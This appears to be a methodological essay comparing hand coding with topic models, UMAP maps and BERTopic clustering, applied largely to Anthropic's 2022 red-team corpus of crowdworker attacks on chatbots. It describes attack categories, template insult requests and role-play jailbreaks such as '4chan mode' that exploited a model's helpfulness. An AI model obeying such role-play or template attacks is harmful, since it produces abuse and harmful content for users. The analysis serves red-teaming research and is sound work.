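The grounded theory analysis took two researchers several hours a week for about two and a half months. One researcher ran the topic model, interpreted it and wrote up the results in a few hours over two days. Most of the difference was reading time. The grounded theorists read every answer several times, whereas interpreting the topic model meant reading the top 50 answers for each of seven topics, which is at most 350 answers, or 16 per cent of the total.

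Topic modelling took fewer resources, but the group using it stopped at a list of described topics and did not try to combine them, while the grounded theorists produced an account of self-control that connected all their themes. Reading every answer also gave the grounded theorists a better chance of noticing something rare. Baumer and colleagues say the most valuable insights from the topic-modelling analysis came from reading the answers themselves, and they recommend using topic models to choose what to read.

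### Hand coding against three computer-assisted methods

In *The Future of Coding* (in print 2021), Nelson and colleagues could calculate scores because they asked the narrower question of whether a computer can find a category that people have already defined. They used articles from *Newsweek*, *Time* and *US News & World Report* published between 1980 and 2012. Coders had marked explicit and implicit mentions of economic inequality before anyone planned to test a computer on the articles. Two-coder reliability for this category was 0.92 in one round and 0.85 in another.

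The first method was supervised learning, in which a program trained on about 500 hand-coded articles labelled the other 750 or so. The second was a dictionary, which marks any article containing a listed word or phrase. The third was unsupervised learning, using topic models and k-means. In the table, precision is the share of articles marked by a method that the coders had also marked, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

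| Method | Mentions it had to find | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | explicit and implicit | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Dictionary from earlier research | explicit only | 0.91 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Dictionary based on the coders' instructions | explicit and implicit | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Structural topic model, 60 topics | explicit only | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| K-means, 30 clusters | explicit only | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

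Supervised learning did best, even though it also had to find implicit mentions. A 1994 article, "Reining in the Rich", shows why the earlier dictionary missed so much: it describes low-paid workers subsidising wealthy pensioners through a payroll tax, but uses none of the listed phrases. The supervised program and the topic model both identified it. However, the supervised program wrongly classified "The Growing Gap in Retraining", a 1983 article, as being about inequality. The article uses many words associated with inequality but is about workers' skills.

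The topic model's score also depended on the hand coding. To convert topic weights into yes-or-no labels, the researchers set a cutoff at the 95th percentile of the weights among articles that coders had marked irrelevant, which requires coded articles.

These results look much worse for unsupervised methods than those of the Facebook study, but the two studies used different tests. Nelson and colleagues tested for a match article by article, and the Facebook topics might have scored badly on that too. The texts also differ, since a survey answer is usually about one thing, unlike many of the magazine articles. Nelson and colleagues conclude that k-means is better suited to texts with a single focus, such as tweets and press releases.

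### From survey answers to attacks

The two-to-two pattern should also appear in attack transcripts, and may be stronger there, because subject and tactic vary independently. Researchers will probably have to set some topics aside. A corpus with several languages could produce a topic like number 6, and attackers who discuss their instructions could produce one like number 9.

Reading only 350 transcripts from Anthropic's release would save more time but leave a larger part unread, because 350 is less than 1 per cent of the release.

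The magazine study suggests that tactics will be harder to identify than subjects. The subject of an attack often runs through the whole conversation, as the main topic of an article does, while a tactic may take up one sentence. Nelson and colleagues originally hoped to code how articles framed the causes of inequality and its solutions, but gave up because the mentions were so difficult to code reliably. Small choices of vocabulary could also matter. Topic 4 relied on "only" and "just", which many standard lists of common words to delete would have removed.

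The close match between the two methods in the Facebook study may not hold for red-team transcripts. Respondents all answered the same two questions, usually briefly, whereas an attacker can ask for anything and keep going for many turns. The respondents also had no reason to hide what they meant. People who felt guilty often wrote "guilty", which helped both the readers and the topic model. An attacker trying to get past a refusal has good reason to avoid the obvious words, and attackers don't say when they are trying to wear a chatbot down.

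A survey answer also has one speaker, while a transcript has two. The model's replies may contain more words than the attacker's messages, so LDA could form a topic around the phrasing of refusals. Removing the replies would prevent that, but LDA would still discard the order of the attacker's messages.

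## Anthropic's 2022 red-team release: an embedding map and hand-applied tags

Ganguli and colleagues used both methods on their own corpus. They placed all 38,961 attacks on a two-dimensional map and labelled the groups they saw, and they paid reviewers to tag a random sample of 1,000. Unlike Baumer and colleagues' study of the Facebook survey, theirs was not designed to compare the methods, and the map and the tags cover different sets of transcripts, so any comparison between them is rough.

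### How the corpus came about

Anthropic collected the attacks between November 2021 and June 2022 from 324 crowdworkers in the United States, 307 recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 through Upwork. It instructed them to "make the AI behave badly" in an open-ended conversation. The workers saw a short list of example topics but did not have to use them. Anthropic asked them to be creative, avoid obvious profanity, keep to one topic per attack and write a short description of their plan before they started.

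At each turn, the worker saw two replies and picked the more harmful one. Most conversations lasted one to four turns. Afterwards, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). By these ratings, about 35 per cent of attacks succeeded.

The workers attacked four types of model without knowing which one they had:

- a plain language model, which had seen one example conversation
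- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation (the prompted model)
- a rejection-sampling model, which generated 16 replies and offered the worker only the two that scored as least harmful
- a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to be helpful and harmless.

Each type came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. The attacks were unevenly spread across these 12 models. The 52-billion-parameter prompted model received 17,739 of them, or 46 per cent, because the team needed many examples from it to train the program that scores harmlessness.

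Newer models replaced all 12 long ago, so the success rates are now mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the data. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 red-teaming papers and lists the release among the sources those papers used for their categories of harm. Other researchers have regrouped the attacks with BERTopic and k-means. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues) audits the Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Anthropic distributes alongside the attacks.

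About 50 people wrote roughly 80 per cent of the attacks, or around 620 each, while the other 270 or so workers averaged fewer than 30. Only 115 workers answered a demographic survey. Of these, 94 were white, none was under 25 and two were 65 or older. The survey was anonymous, so Ganguli and colleagues could not check whether different groups of people tried different attacks.

Pay also influenced what people wrote. Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so faster workers earned more per hour. Some saved time with templates, such as "tell me an insulting term for X that starts with a Y". A tight cluster might therefore come from one worker's template, and a common tag might reflect the interests of a few busy workers. The released file includes an anonymous ID for each worker, so a researcher can count how many people contributed to a cluster or tag before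 calling it a common type of attack.

### How the team made the map

The embeddings came from the 52-billion-parameter prompted model. A language model breaks a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers that it updates layer by layer. Ganguli and colleagues took the lists from layer 48 and averaged them over all the tokens in each transcript.

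By a rough calculation, layer 48 is about three quarters of the way through the model. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), which describes the underlying models, gives the length of each token's list as 128 times the number of layers. A model of this kind has about 12 × layers × length² parameters. With 64 layers, the length is 8,192, and the formula gives 12 × 64 × 8,192², or about 51.5 billion parameters. Each transcript therefore became a list of about 8,192 numbers.

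The model was trained to predict the next token and to hold a conversation, not to give similar texts similar embeddings. The team expected transcripts with similar meanings to end up close together, but described this as an intuition. The method has one advantage over the topic models in the Facebook and magazine studies: each token's list of numbers depends on the text before it, so the average keeps some trace of context and word order.

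The average also includes the chatbot's replies, and longer messages count for more. If an attacker writes 40 tokens and the chatbot writes 160, the embedding is 0.2 times the average for the attacker's tokens plus 0.8 times the average for the chatbot's. Two identical requests could appear in different places on the map because one model refused at length and another complied. This matters because the transcripts come from four types of model, and especially because the rejection-sampling models tended to be evasive.

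The team then used UMAP to reduce each embedding to a point on a two-dimensional map, and coloured each point by the worker's own rating of success. They read attacks, drew ellipses by hand around groups that seemed to share a theme, and labelled them. Ganguli and colleagues call these groups clusters but describe no clustering algorithm.

A September 2022 policy memo by Ganguli and colleagues shows about 25 labels. Some are broad, such as "crime" and "offensive language", and others are narrow, such as "identity theft", "piracy", "doxxing" and "insults based on physical characteristics". The template attacks have their own label, "offensive terms starting with given letter".

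### What UMAP preserves and what it distorts

UMAP begins by finding each text's nearest neighbours in the original space, using a number of neighbours, k, that the researcher chooses. It gives each neighbour a weight:

weight = exp(−(d − d₁) / s)

Here d is the distance to the neighbour and d₁ is the distance to the text's nearest neighbour, which therefore has a weight of 1. UMAP chooses s separately for each text so that the weights of its k neighbours add up to log₂ k.

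Suppose k is 3, so the weights must add up to about 1.58. One text is in a crowded region and the other is in a sparse one.

| | Distances to three nearest neighbours | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text in a crowded region | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 1, 0.41, 0.17 |
| Text in a sparse region | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 0.41, 0.17 |

The weights are the same, although the second text's neighbours are ten times as far away. UMAP combines the two weights for each pair of texts, one in each direction, then arranges the points on the map by pulling strongly linked pairs together and pushing other pairs apart. Because UMAP has already rescaled the distances, a loose collection of requests about crime can look as compact as a batch of near-identical template attacks.

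*Understanding How Dimension Reduction Tools Work* (2020) distinguishes methods that preserve local structure (which points are neighbours) from methods that preserve global structure (the larger distances across the dataset). UMAP is a local method, and the original paper, *UMAP* (2018), acknowledges that the method may not be the best choice for someone mainly interested in global structure. Two transcripts that are side by side on Anthropic's map probably had similar embeddings, but reducing each embedding from 8,192 numbers to two cannot preserve every relation among them.

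The gaps between groups are harder to interpret. *Enhancing cluster analysis via topological manifold learning* (2022) tested UMAP on data consisting of three separate spheres. UMAP kept the spheres apart but exaggerated their separation and arranged them differently between runs. A wide gap on the map therefore does not show that two kinds of attack are very different. Clusters that are close on a UMAP plot may be far apart in the original data, as *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) explains. The areas of the clusters can also mislead, according to *Cluster and then Embed* (2025).

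*ClusterGraph* (2024) checks a UMAP plot of protein measurements in mice by measuring the distances between clusters in the original ten-dimensional space. One cluster looks like an outlier at the top left of the plot, but it is not an outlier in the original space. There, it is closer to one of the other clusters than a group that UMAP put near the centre is. Researchers could do the same check for red-team attacks before concluding, for example, that requests for drugs resemble requests for weapons.

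UMAP can change data that needs no reduction. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) describes a test on points that already formed a flat ring. UMAP started from the correct picture and still altered the ring over 10,000 rounds.

UMAP can also find patterns in noise, which its original paper compares to people seeing constellations among the stars. This risk falls as the dataset grows, so it may be modest for nearly 39,000 attacks. People also read attacks before labelling them, which is better evidence for the themes than the shapes on the map. But the reading can only confirm that an ellipse contains a recognisable theme, not that it contains most of the attacks with that theme or that the space around it is really empty.

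### A second map of the same attacks

In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) later compared Anthropic's attacks with three other collections: attacks from an exercise at the hacker convention DEF CON, their own attacks on a Google model, and ordinary users' conversations in which the user had flagged the model's behaviour as undesirable. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each of the four collections, converted them to vectors with a different embedding model, Gecko, and mapped them with UMAP, using the five nearest neighbours of each conversation.

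They then divided the map into 20 clusters with an algorithm that started with single conversations and repeatedly merged nearby groups. Because the algorithm used positions on the flat map rather than the original embeddings, a false gap in UMAP's layout could become a cluster boundary. Two reviewers named the clusters independently and disagreed about only two of the 20, which a third reviewer helped to settle. This is good agreement about what the clusters contain, but it does not test where the boundaries should be.

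The clusters with the most Anthropic attacks, out of 3,767 in the comparison, were:

| Cluster name, shortened | Anthropic attacks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 797 | 21% |
| Creative writing, sexually explicit material | 613 | 16% |
| Crime, malicious use | 564 | 15% |
| Drugs, explosives | 348 | 9% |
| Hate towards demographic groups | 346 | 9% |

Some findings appear in both maps. Ganguli and colleagues found 916 attacks designed to obtain personal information, or 2.4 per cent of the corpus. Weidinger and colleagues found 122 Anthropic attacks, or 3.2 per cent, in a cluster about personal and financial data and celebrities. The shares are similar, although the definitions differ.

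The clustering captured smaller groups less well. None of the 20 cluster names mentions animal abuse or misinformation, both of which had labels on the first map. The clusters divide nearly 14,800 conversations, an average of about 740 each, so a small group of attacks will usually end up inside a larger one. People drawing ellipses by eye could mark a group of any size.

The second map also supports the concern that the chatbot's replies affect the clusters. One cluster was named "Refusal, AI training" and another "Punting/Unable To Respond", so at least some conversations were grouped together because of the chatbot's answers. Weidinger and colleagues warn that differences in style between models may have influenced their embeddings. They also note that UMAP assumes the data are spread uniformly over some underlying surface, which is unlikely when attackers find a strategy that works and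 keep using it.

### The review task and the 20 tags

For the tags, Ganguli and colleagues randomly sampled 500 attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model and 500 on the RLHF model of the same size. Three reviewers read each transcript, rated the attack's success and chose up to two of the 20 tags, so a transcript in the released file can have as many as six. Anyone using the file has to decide whether to count a tag that only one reviewer chose.

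The reviewers all came from Upwork and earned at least $20 an hour. They shared a chat channel where they could discuss examples and ask the researchers questions. The channel was partly meant to keep them from feeling isolated while reading upsetting material, and it probably made their tagging more consistent. Also for their protection, they could preview transcripts and skip them, so the tags may under-represent the most disturbing attacks.

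How the team chose the tags also limits what they can reveal. When drawing up the list, the team read the 100 most harmful conversations, which are about 0.25% of the corpus and not typical of it. Attacks that the models usually resisted would seldom appear among them. In open coding, the readers would also have sampled failed and ordinary attacks, and added codes until new transcripts no longer required them.

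The five most common tags were "Discrimination & injustice", "Hate speech & offensive language", "Violence & incitement", "Non violent unethical behavior" and "Bullying & harassment". Less common tags included "Self harm", "Terrorism & organized crime" and "Animal abuse". The tag "Other" was also common.

These counts describe only the 1,000 sampled attacks, which come from two of the twelve models. Those two models account for just 53 per cent of all attacks in the corpus. The sample also gives them equal weight, although the prompted model received nearly six times as many attacks as the RLHF model. An estimate of how common a tag was across both models would need to weight each half of the sample by the number of attacks its model received.

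The released file may contain fewer tagged transcripts than the 1,000 the paper implies. Harandizadeh, Salinas and Morstatter (2024), who used the tags to check topics from BERTopic in *Risk and Response in Large Language Models*, counted 742.

The paper reports several values of Fleiss's kappa, and a reader could easily mistake them for agreement on the tags. All of them measure agreement about whether an attack succeeded:

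| Raters | Rating | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker and three reviewers | Five-point scale | 0.32 |
| The attacker and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or failure | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success or failure | 0.55 |

Fleiss's kappa does not account for the order of the ratings, so a 3 and a 4 count as much of a disagreement as a 0 and a 4. This helps explain why agreement rose when the team reduced the scale to two values. It rose again when the team left out the ratings from the attackers, who may have judged their own work by what they were trying to achieve.

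None of this shows whether reviewers agreed on the tags. Two people who agree that an attack worked could still choose different tags for it. Ganguli and colleagues report no kappa for the tags or for the labels on the map.

### Comparing the map with the tags

The paper also gives no figure for how well the map and the tags agree, so the two can be compared only by which kinds of attack appear in each.

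| Kind of attack | On the map | In the tags |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for personal information | A cluster of 916 attacks | Not among the five most common |
| Misinformation | A small cluster of clever and subtle attempts | A tag shared with conspiracy theories |
| Insults made from a template | A label of their own | No separate tag |
| Lying, cheating and similar behaviour | "Cheating", but no general label | One of the five most common |
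| Animal abuse | A small cluster | A rare tag |
| Attacks that fit no category | Points outside the ellipses | "Other", which was common |

The clearest match is animal abuse, which is rare in both the embedding map and the hand-applied tags. Violence, drugs and discriminatory language also appear in both, as one would expect of topics that have distinctive vocabularies and are usually included in lists of harms.

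The map showed repetition better than the hand-applied tags did. A reviewer who saw one request for an insult beginning with a certain letter would reasonably tag it as hate speech or offensive language. Only someone looking at many transcripts together would notice that the request came from a template. Finding the template is useful for understanding how the workers produced the data, but it does not identify a new kind of harm.

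The map also covered 39 times as many transcripts. Suppose the corpus contained 50 attacks of some unusual type. A random sample of 1,000 transcripts would contain 1.3 of them on average and miss them all about 27 per cent of the time. All 50 would be on the map, but someone would still have to notice them, which is more likely if their embeddings are close together.

The tags were better at grouping attacks that a person considers similar for a moral reason. Lying to an employer, cheating in an exam and deceiving a partner involve different people, places and words. A reviewer can put all three under "Non violent unethical behavior", whereas an embedding may scatter them. The Facebook readers did something similar when they grouped funerals and work pages as triggers for returning. The tag also picked out attacks that succeeded relatively often compared with the other four common types.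 Ganguli and colleagues suggest that these attacks may have been more subtle.

"Other" is the least satisfying result of the tagging because it shows that the list was incomplete but not what was missing. The next step would have been to read the transcripts tagged "Other" and write new codes for them. It would also have helped to locate them on the map, where a cluster might have revealed a missing tag, while a scatter might have meant that "Other" was a mixture of rare attacks and unclear ones.

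An outside researcher cannot easily compare the original map's clusters with the tags, because the released file has the transcripts and tags but no map positions, and Anthropic has not released the model that made the embeddings. The team also filtered out possible addresses, phone numbers and other personal details before releasing the data, so the public texts may differ from those used for the map, particularly in the personal-information cluster. A later study can build its own clusters and compare them with the tags, but its results will not apply to the clusters marked by ellipses on the 2022 map.

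### Attacks missing from both

Neither the map nor the tags could show attacks that the workers never tried. For example, no one requested malicious code, even though Python made up about 10 per cent of the underlying models' training data, according to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. Ganguli and colleagues had in mind requests such as a program for a denial-of-service attack, which disables a website by flooding it with traffic. They considered mentioning code in the instructions but wanted to leave room for creativity. They suggest that people with more technical expertise might have thought of asking for malicious code.

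Anthropic staff discovered role-play attacks, such as "4chan mode", that worked against the RLHF model, one of the models in the study, by exploiting its helpfulness. Even if the crowdworkers had tried these attacks, the harm tags would have recorded what the character said and not the role-play that produced it.

Comparing the corpus with another one can expose such gaps. In the comparison by Weidinger and colleagues, the cluster about image analysis and software contained 426 of the 3,165 conversations that ordinary users had flagged (13 per cent), but only one of the 3,767 Anthropic attacks. Part of the difference must come from the products, since the users had a newer system that could do more. Flagged conversations also may not be attacks. But the workers in 2022 could have asked for code, and finding only one of their attacks in this cluster fits the team's observation that they did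 not.

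## Thirty-eight machine topics checked against human tags

Harandizadeh and colleagues clustered the released transcripts with BERTopic and compared the clusters with the reviewers' tags, a comparison the 2022 team had not made. Their study is the most direct test of clusters against human labels on this corpus.

The test was a by-product of an attempt to learn whether Anthropic's preference model, which scores how harmless a reply is, treats some kinds of harm as worse than others. This required knowing what kind of harm each of the 38,961 attacks involved, but only 742 of them, or 1.9 per cent, had tags (the paper prints 0.02 per cent, apparently a proportion with a percentage sign added). The researchers therefore used clustering to sort the whole corpus and the 742 tagged transcripts to check the sorting.

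### From transcripts to topics

Grootendorst (2022), in *BERTopic*, treats topic modelling as a clustering task. The package works in four stages, and a researcher can change the tool at each one. Harandizadeh and colleagues made these choices:

| Stage | Tool | Main settings |
|---|---|---|
| Embed each transcript | all-mpnet-base-v2 | Whole transcript, including the replies |
| Reduce the embeddings | UMAP | 5 numbers per transcript, 15 nearest neighbours |
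| Group the transcripts | HDBSCAN | At least 150 transcripts per cluster |
| Describe each group | Class-based TF-IDF | Single words and two-word phrases |

The embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, suits the task better than the one behind the 2022 map. It was trained to give similar texts similar embeddings, as Grootendorst recommends, whereas Ganguli and colleagues averaged the internal numbers of a chatbot.

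The second stage uses UMAP to reduce each text to five dimensions, because distances become less informative as the number of dimensions increases. With hundreds of dimensions, a text's nearest neighbour can be almost as far away as the most distant text. Five dimensions preserve more information than the two of a printed map, but HDBSCAN still works on distances that UMAP has altered.

Class-based TF-IDF supplies the words that describe each cluster. It joins all the texts in a cluster into one long document and gives each word a weight:

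weight of word t in cluster c = (count of t in c) × log(1 + A / count of t in all clusters)

Here A is the average number of words per cluster. The first factor rewards words that are common in the cluster, and the second reduces the weight of words that are common everywhere. Suppose there are 38 clusters of 10,000 words each, and one is about drugs. With natural logarithms and made-up counts, three of its words get these weights:

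| Word | Count in the drug cluster | Count in all clusters | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 400 | 500 | 1,218 |
| cocaine | 150 | 150 | 632 |
| assistant | 500 | 19,000 | 211 |

"Assistant" is the most frequent of the three but gets the lowest weight, because it appears in every transcript as the label for the chatbot's turns.

The speaker labels reappear in the two-word keywords. The keywords for the theft topic include "human steal", "steal car" and "car assistant". The question "How do I steal a car?", with a speaker label on either side, becomes "human steal car assistant" once common English words are removed, and that string contains all three phrases. Other keywords probably come from the chatbot. The phrases "hotline 800" in the violence topic and "animal control" in the animal topic sound more like advice to call somebody than like anything an attacker would type.

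These words do not affect the grouping, because BERTopic chooses them after it forms the clusters. This is an advantage over LDA, where deleting common words can change the topics themselves. But the word list can mislead readers about why the transcripts were grouped together, because it comes from a bag of words and ignores the context that the embedding captures.

Grootendorst compared BERTopic with other topic models on news articles, forum posts and tweets. On BBC news, BERTopic's average coherence score was 0.167, against 0.014 for LDA. Coherence measures whether a topic's words tend to occur together, and Grootendorst calls it a proxy for what is essentially a subjective judgement. A topic could be coherent and still not match any category a reader would use.

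Grootendorst also acknowledges that BERTopic assigns each text to a single topic, though many texts have several. Harandizadeh and colleagues considered this acceptable because Anthropic had asked the crowdworkers to keep to one topic per attack. That seems reasonable for the subject of an attack, but an attack on one subject can still involve several kinds of harm. For example, a joke about a colleague's weight could be both harassment and discrimination.

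### How HDBSCAN decides what to leave out

HDBSCAN produces outliers because it looks for dense regions separated by sparse ones, and groups only the texts in the dense regions it selects.

It first measures how crowded each text's surroundings are. The documentation for the hdbscan software defines a text's core distance as the distance to its kth nearest neighbour. The algorithm then replaces the distance between texts a and b with a new one:

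new distance = max(core distance of a, core distance of b, original distance between a and b)

Most distances stay the same in crowded regions, where core distances are small, but grow in sparse ones. For example, two near-identical requests might be only 0.1 apart, but if the kth neighbour of each is 0.9 away, their new distance is 0.9, and the algorithm treats them as isolated texts.

Next, HDBSCAN links all the texts and removes the links from longest to shortest, which gradually breaks the corpus into pieces. If both pieces of a split are at least as large as the minimum cluster size, the algorithm counts them as two new clusters. If one is smaller, its texts drop out of the cluster, and the rest continues as the same cluster.

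This produces a tree of clusters within clusters. To choose which ones to keep, the algorithm gives each cluster a stability score, which is the sum over its members of 1 / (distance at which the member left) − 1 / (distance at which the cluster formed). It keeps a cluster if its score is higher than the combined score of the clusters inside it.

Suppose the minimum cluster size is three, and eight transcripts about crime separate from the rest at a distance of 1. One of them, about forging a painting, separates from the others at 0.8. The remaining seven split at 0.5 into four about drugs and three about theft. The drug transcripts stay together until 0.2, and the theft transcripts until 0.25.

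| Cluster | Calculation | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 7 × (1/0.5 − 1/1) + 1 × (1/0.8 − 1/1) | 7.25 |
| Drugs | 4 × (1/0.2 − 1/0.5) | 12 |
| Theft | 3 × (1/0.25 − 1/0.5) | 6 |

The drug and theft clusters have a combined score of 18, so the algorithm keeps them and discards the crime cluster. The forgery request belonged only to the crime cluster, so it becomes an outlier, even though a reader would easily classify it as a crime.

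The settings affect how many texts are left as noise. Scikit-learn's *Demo of HDBSCAN clustering algorithm* explains that groups below the minimum size remain as noise, but that too low a minimum produces false sub-clusters. A higher k also makes the clustering more conservative, according to hdbscan's guide to choosing parameters. By default, k equals the minimum cluster size, as hdbscan's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain. Harandizadeh and colleagues list no separate value, so k was presumably 150. A transcript would then have needed about 150 others nearby to count as being in a dense region, which is a hard condition for an unusual attack to meet.

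### The 11,365 outliers

BERTopic found 38 topics containing 27,596 transcripts. The other 11,365, or 29 per cent, were outliers.

One might hope that these were mostly failed or half-hearted attempts. The crowdworkers' ratings suggest otherwise:

| | Transcripts | Rated 4, "very successful" | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a topic | 27,596 | 6,377 | 23.1% |
| Outliers | 11,365 | 2,557 | 22.5% |

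These shares count only the top rating, so they are lower than the 35 per cent success rate that Ganguli and colleagues report. The 38 topics alone would leave out 2,557 of the most successful attacks, or 29 per cent.

The outliers were also spread evenly across the four model types, making up 28 to 30 per cent of the transcripts from each. Their subjects may have been too rare to form a cluster or, like the forged painting, recognisable to a reader but too far from the selected clusters. Reading a random hundred outliers would have given a rough idea of how many were of each kind.

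### What the topics contained

The largest topic, with 3,484 transcripts, is about race. The smallest, with 152, is about stabbing and is just above the minimum of 150. Seven topics contain 61 per cent of the grouped transcripts: race, theft, sex, conversation with the chatbot itself, personal information, drugs and violence.

Some of the small groups from the 2022 map reappeared as topics, including piracy (250 transcripts) and insults about people's weight (232). Harandizadeh and colleagues matched another topic, with 172 transcripts, to the map's label for offensive terms starting with a given letter. Two topics cover animals, one about killing and cruelty (476 transcripts) and one about dogs (251).

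The topic about addresses and phone numbers has 1,713 transcripts, nearly twice the 916 in the cluster that Ganguli and colleagues found on their map. The subject was easy to find in both analyses, so it is probably a distinct part of the corpus.

The topic is also unevenly distributed across the models. It contains 6.2 per cent of the attacks on the prompted models, 3.1 per cent on the RLHF models, 1.5 per cent on the plain models and 1.0 per cent on the rejection-sampling models. Anthropic assigned workers to models at random, so one might expect similar shares. The replies may have affected the clustering, since a chatbot that recites a street address makes a transcript look more like others with addresses than an evasive chatbot does. The low share for the plain models counts against this, because they had no safety training to make them evasive. Timing could also explain some of the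 difference. Anthropic built the rejection-sampling and RLHF models using attacks on the prompted models, so workers attacked them later, when the busiest workers may have moved on to other subjects.

The clustering found one topic that had no counterpart among the existing labels. It is sizeable, with 626 transcripts, and its keywords include "hacking", "passwords" and "malware". Harandizadeh and colleagues matched it to "identity theft" because nothing in their list of tags and map labels mentions hacking. Ganguli and colleagues observed that nobody tested the models' ability to write code. The hacking topic is consistent with that, since people can ask how to get into an account without requesting a program.

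Some human tags also had only one matching topic or none. "Non violent unethical behavior", which covers lying and cheating, was among the reviewers' five most common tags, but its only matching topic is about pranks and has 313 transcripts. No topic matched "Fraud & deception" or "Bullying & harassment", although bullying was also among the five most common tags. Attacks with these tags must be spread among other topics and the outliers, as expected if embeddings scatter lies told in different settings.

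### From a topic to a type of risk

To compare topics with tags, Harandizadeh and colleagues had to translate both into the same categories. They used the categories of Do-Not-Answer, a 2023 set of 939 prompts that a responsible model should decline. It divides risks into five broad classes:

- **Malicious uses:** people using the model for harmful purposes.
- **Information hazards:** the model revealing private or safety-critical information.
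- **Discrimination and offensive content:** the model repeating unjust, hateful or toxic material.
- **Misinformation harms:** the model spreading false or misleading information.
- **Human-chatbot interaction harms:** harms from the conversation itself, such as emotional dependence or poor handling of a mental health problem.

The researchers did the translation by hand in two steps. They first matched each topic to a label from Anthropic's release, either a reviewer's tag or a label from the 2022 map. They then matched each label to a narrower Do-Not-Answer category, which already belonged to one of the five classes.

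The drug topic has 1,601 transcripts and keywords such as "sell drugs", "cocaine" and "heroin". The researchers matched it to the map label "making & smuggling drugs", and that label to the narrow category "Illegal Drugs and Substances". A reviewer who read one of these transcripts would probably have chosen the tag "Substance abuse & banned substances", which the researchers matched to a different narrow category, "Substance Abuse". Both categories belong to malicious uses, so the topic and the tag agree only at the level of the five broad classes.

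### Agreement with the reviewers

For each class, Harandizadeh and colleagues calculated Cohen's kappa between the yes-or-no answers from the topics and those from the tags. When a transcript had several tags, they used only the first.

Agreement was high for information hazards, malicious uses and discrimination, and poor for misinformation and human-chatbot harms. The paper calls the first three results "perfect" in one sentence and "substantial" a few lines later. On the scale it cites, substantial agreement begins at 0.6 and anything below 0.2 is slight or poor. "Perfect" may be short for "almost perfect", the scale's top band.

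They dropped the two classes with poor agreement and kept the other three, which contain 24,017 transcripts, or 62 per cent of the corpus. They suggest that the crowdworkers may have tagged imprecisely or the algorithm may have categorised the transcripts inaccurately. Their tables suggest another explanation, that the hand-made matches gave these two classes little chance of agreement.

### Why two classes failed

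The fourth-largest topic, with 2,463 transcripts, has no subject in the usual sense. Its keywords include "robot", "assistant sorry", "assistant sure" and an insult aimed at the chatbot. Some transcripts may come from people abusing or teasing the chatbot, and others may have little in common except the chat format. The researchers found no suitable label in Anthropic's release, so they skipped the first step and assigned the topic directly to a Do-Not-Answer category, "Treat Chatbot as a Human", which belongs to human-chatbot harms.

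Only one of the reviewers' tags, "Self-harm", leads to that class. The two sides could still have agreed through the topic about suicide, which has 311 transcripts and which the researchers labelled "self harm". But the researchers seem to have counted that topic under malicious uses. They report 12,397 transcripts there, 550 more than the 11,847 in the 18 topics whose labels lead to malicious uses. The suicide topic and the abortion topic, which has 239 transcripts, add up to exactly 550, and no other combination of the leftover topics does.

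So the researchers apparently counted both topics as malicious uses, even though their own table of labels places self-harm under human-chatbot harms and harmful health information under misinformation. This is an inference from the totals, but the totals for discrimination and information hazards match their labels exactly, which makes a coincidence unlikely. The classes would then look like this:

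| Class | Topics | Transcripts | Agreement with tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uses | 20 | 12,397 | High |
| Discrimination and offensive content | 12 | 9,907 | High |
| Human-chatbot interaction harms | 1 | 2,463 | Poor |
| Information hazards | 1 | 1,713 | High |
| Misinformation harms | 4 | 1,116 | Poor |

If the kappa test used the same assignments, its result for human-chatbot harms was almost inevitable, because the reviewers tagged transcripts about self-harm while the algorithm grouped transcripts that were mostly chat with or about the chatbot. Suppose 500 transcripts have both a tag and a topic, with 10 tagged as self-harm, 45 in the chatbot topic and 1 in both. The two methods agree on 447 transcripts, or 89.4 per cent. Chance agreement is 0.02 × 0.09 + 0.98 × 0.91, also 89.4 per cent, so kappa is about zero even if neither the reviewers nor the algorithm made a mistake.

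Misinformation failed for a different reason. Its four topics are Donald Trump and other presidents, Covid-19, companies, and Russia and Ukraine. People spread falsehoods about these subjects, but the subjects themselves are not misinformation. The keywords for the Trump topic are mostly names and offices. The keywords for the company topic include "suck", "employees" and "ceo", which suggests that many attackers wanted the chatbot to insult a business. A reviewer would have tagged such a transcript as offensive language, bullying or "Other".

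False claims can also be about any subject. A conspiracy theory about Jewish people would probably end up in the topic about Jewish people, which the researchers counted as discrimination, while a reviewer might have tagged it "Conspiracy theories & misinformation". Recognising misinformation requires judging whether a statement is false, which the clustering stage does not do. Harandizadeh and colleagues observed that the misinformation transcripts were scattered across their UMAP plot of the corpus. This fits the explanation, though such plots are weak evidence for distances between groups.

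### How much the good results prove

The high agreement on the other three classes shows that the clustering was not arbitrary. Transcripts in the theft, drug and bomb topics mostly had tags for some kind of crime or violence, and transcripts in the race, religion and slur topics mostly had tags for some kind of offence. That may be enough for the researchers' purpose, which was to compare average harmlessness scores across broad classes.

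Kappa for a whole class is a much weaker test of the 38 topics. If BERTopic had put every drug transcript in the theft topic and vice versa, kappa for malicious uses would not have changed, because both topics belong to that class.

The researchers also used the same table to convert both the machine topics and the human tags into classes, so an odd choice in that table may not lower the agreement between them. They placed "adult content" in the class for discrimination and offensive content. The sex topic has 2,877 transcripts, 29 per cent of that class, and its keywords include "consent" and "relationship". If a reviewer tagged one of these transcripts as adult content, its topic and tag matched because both fell in that class, whether or not the transcript discriminated against anybody.

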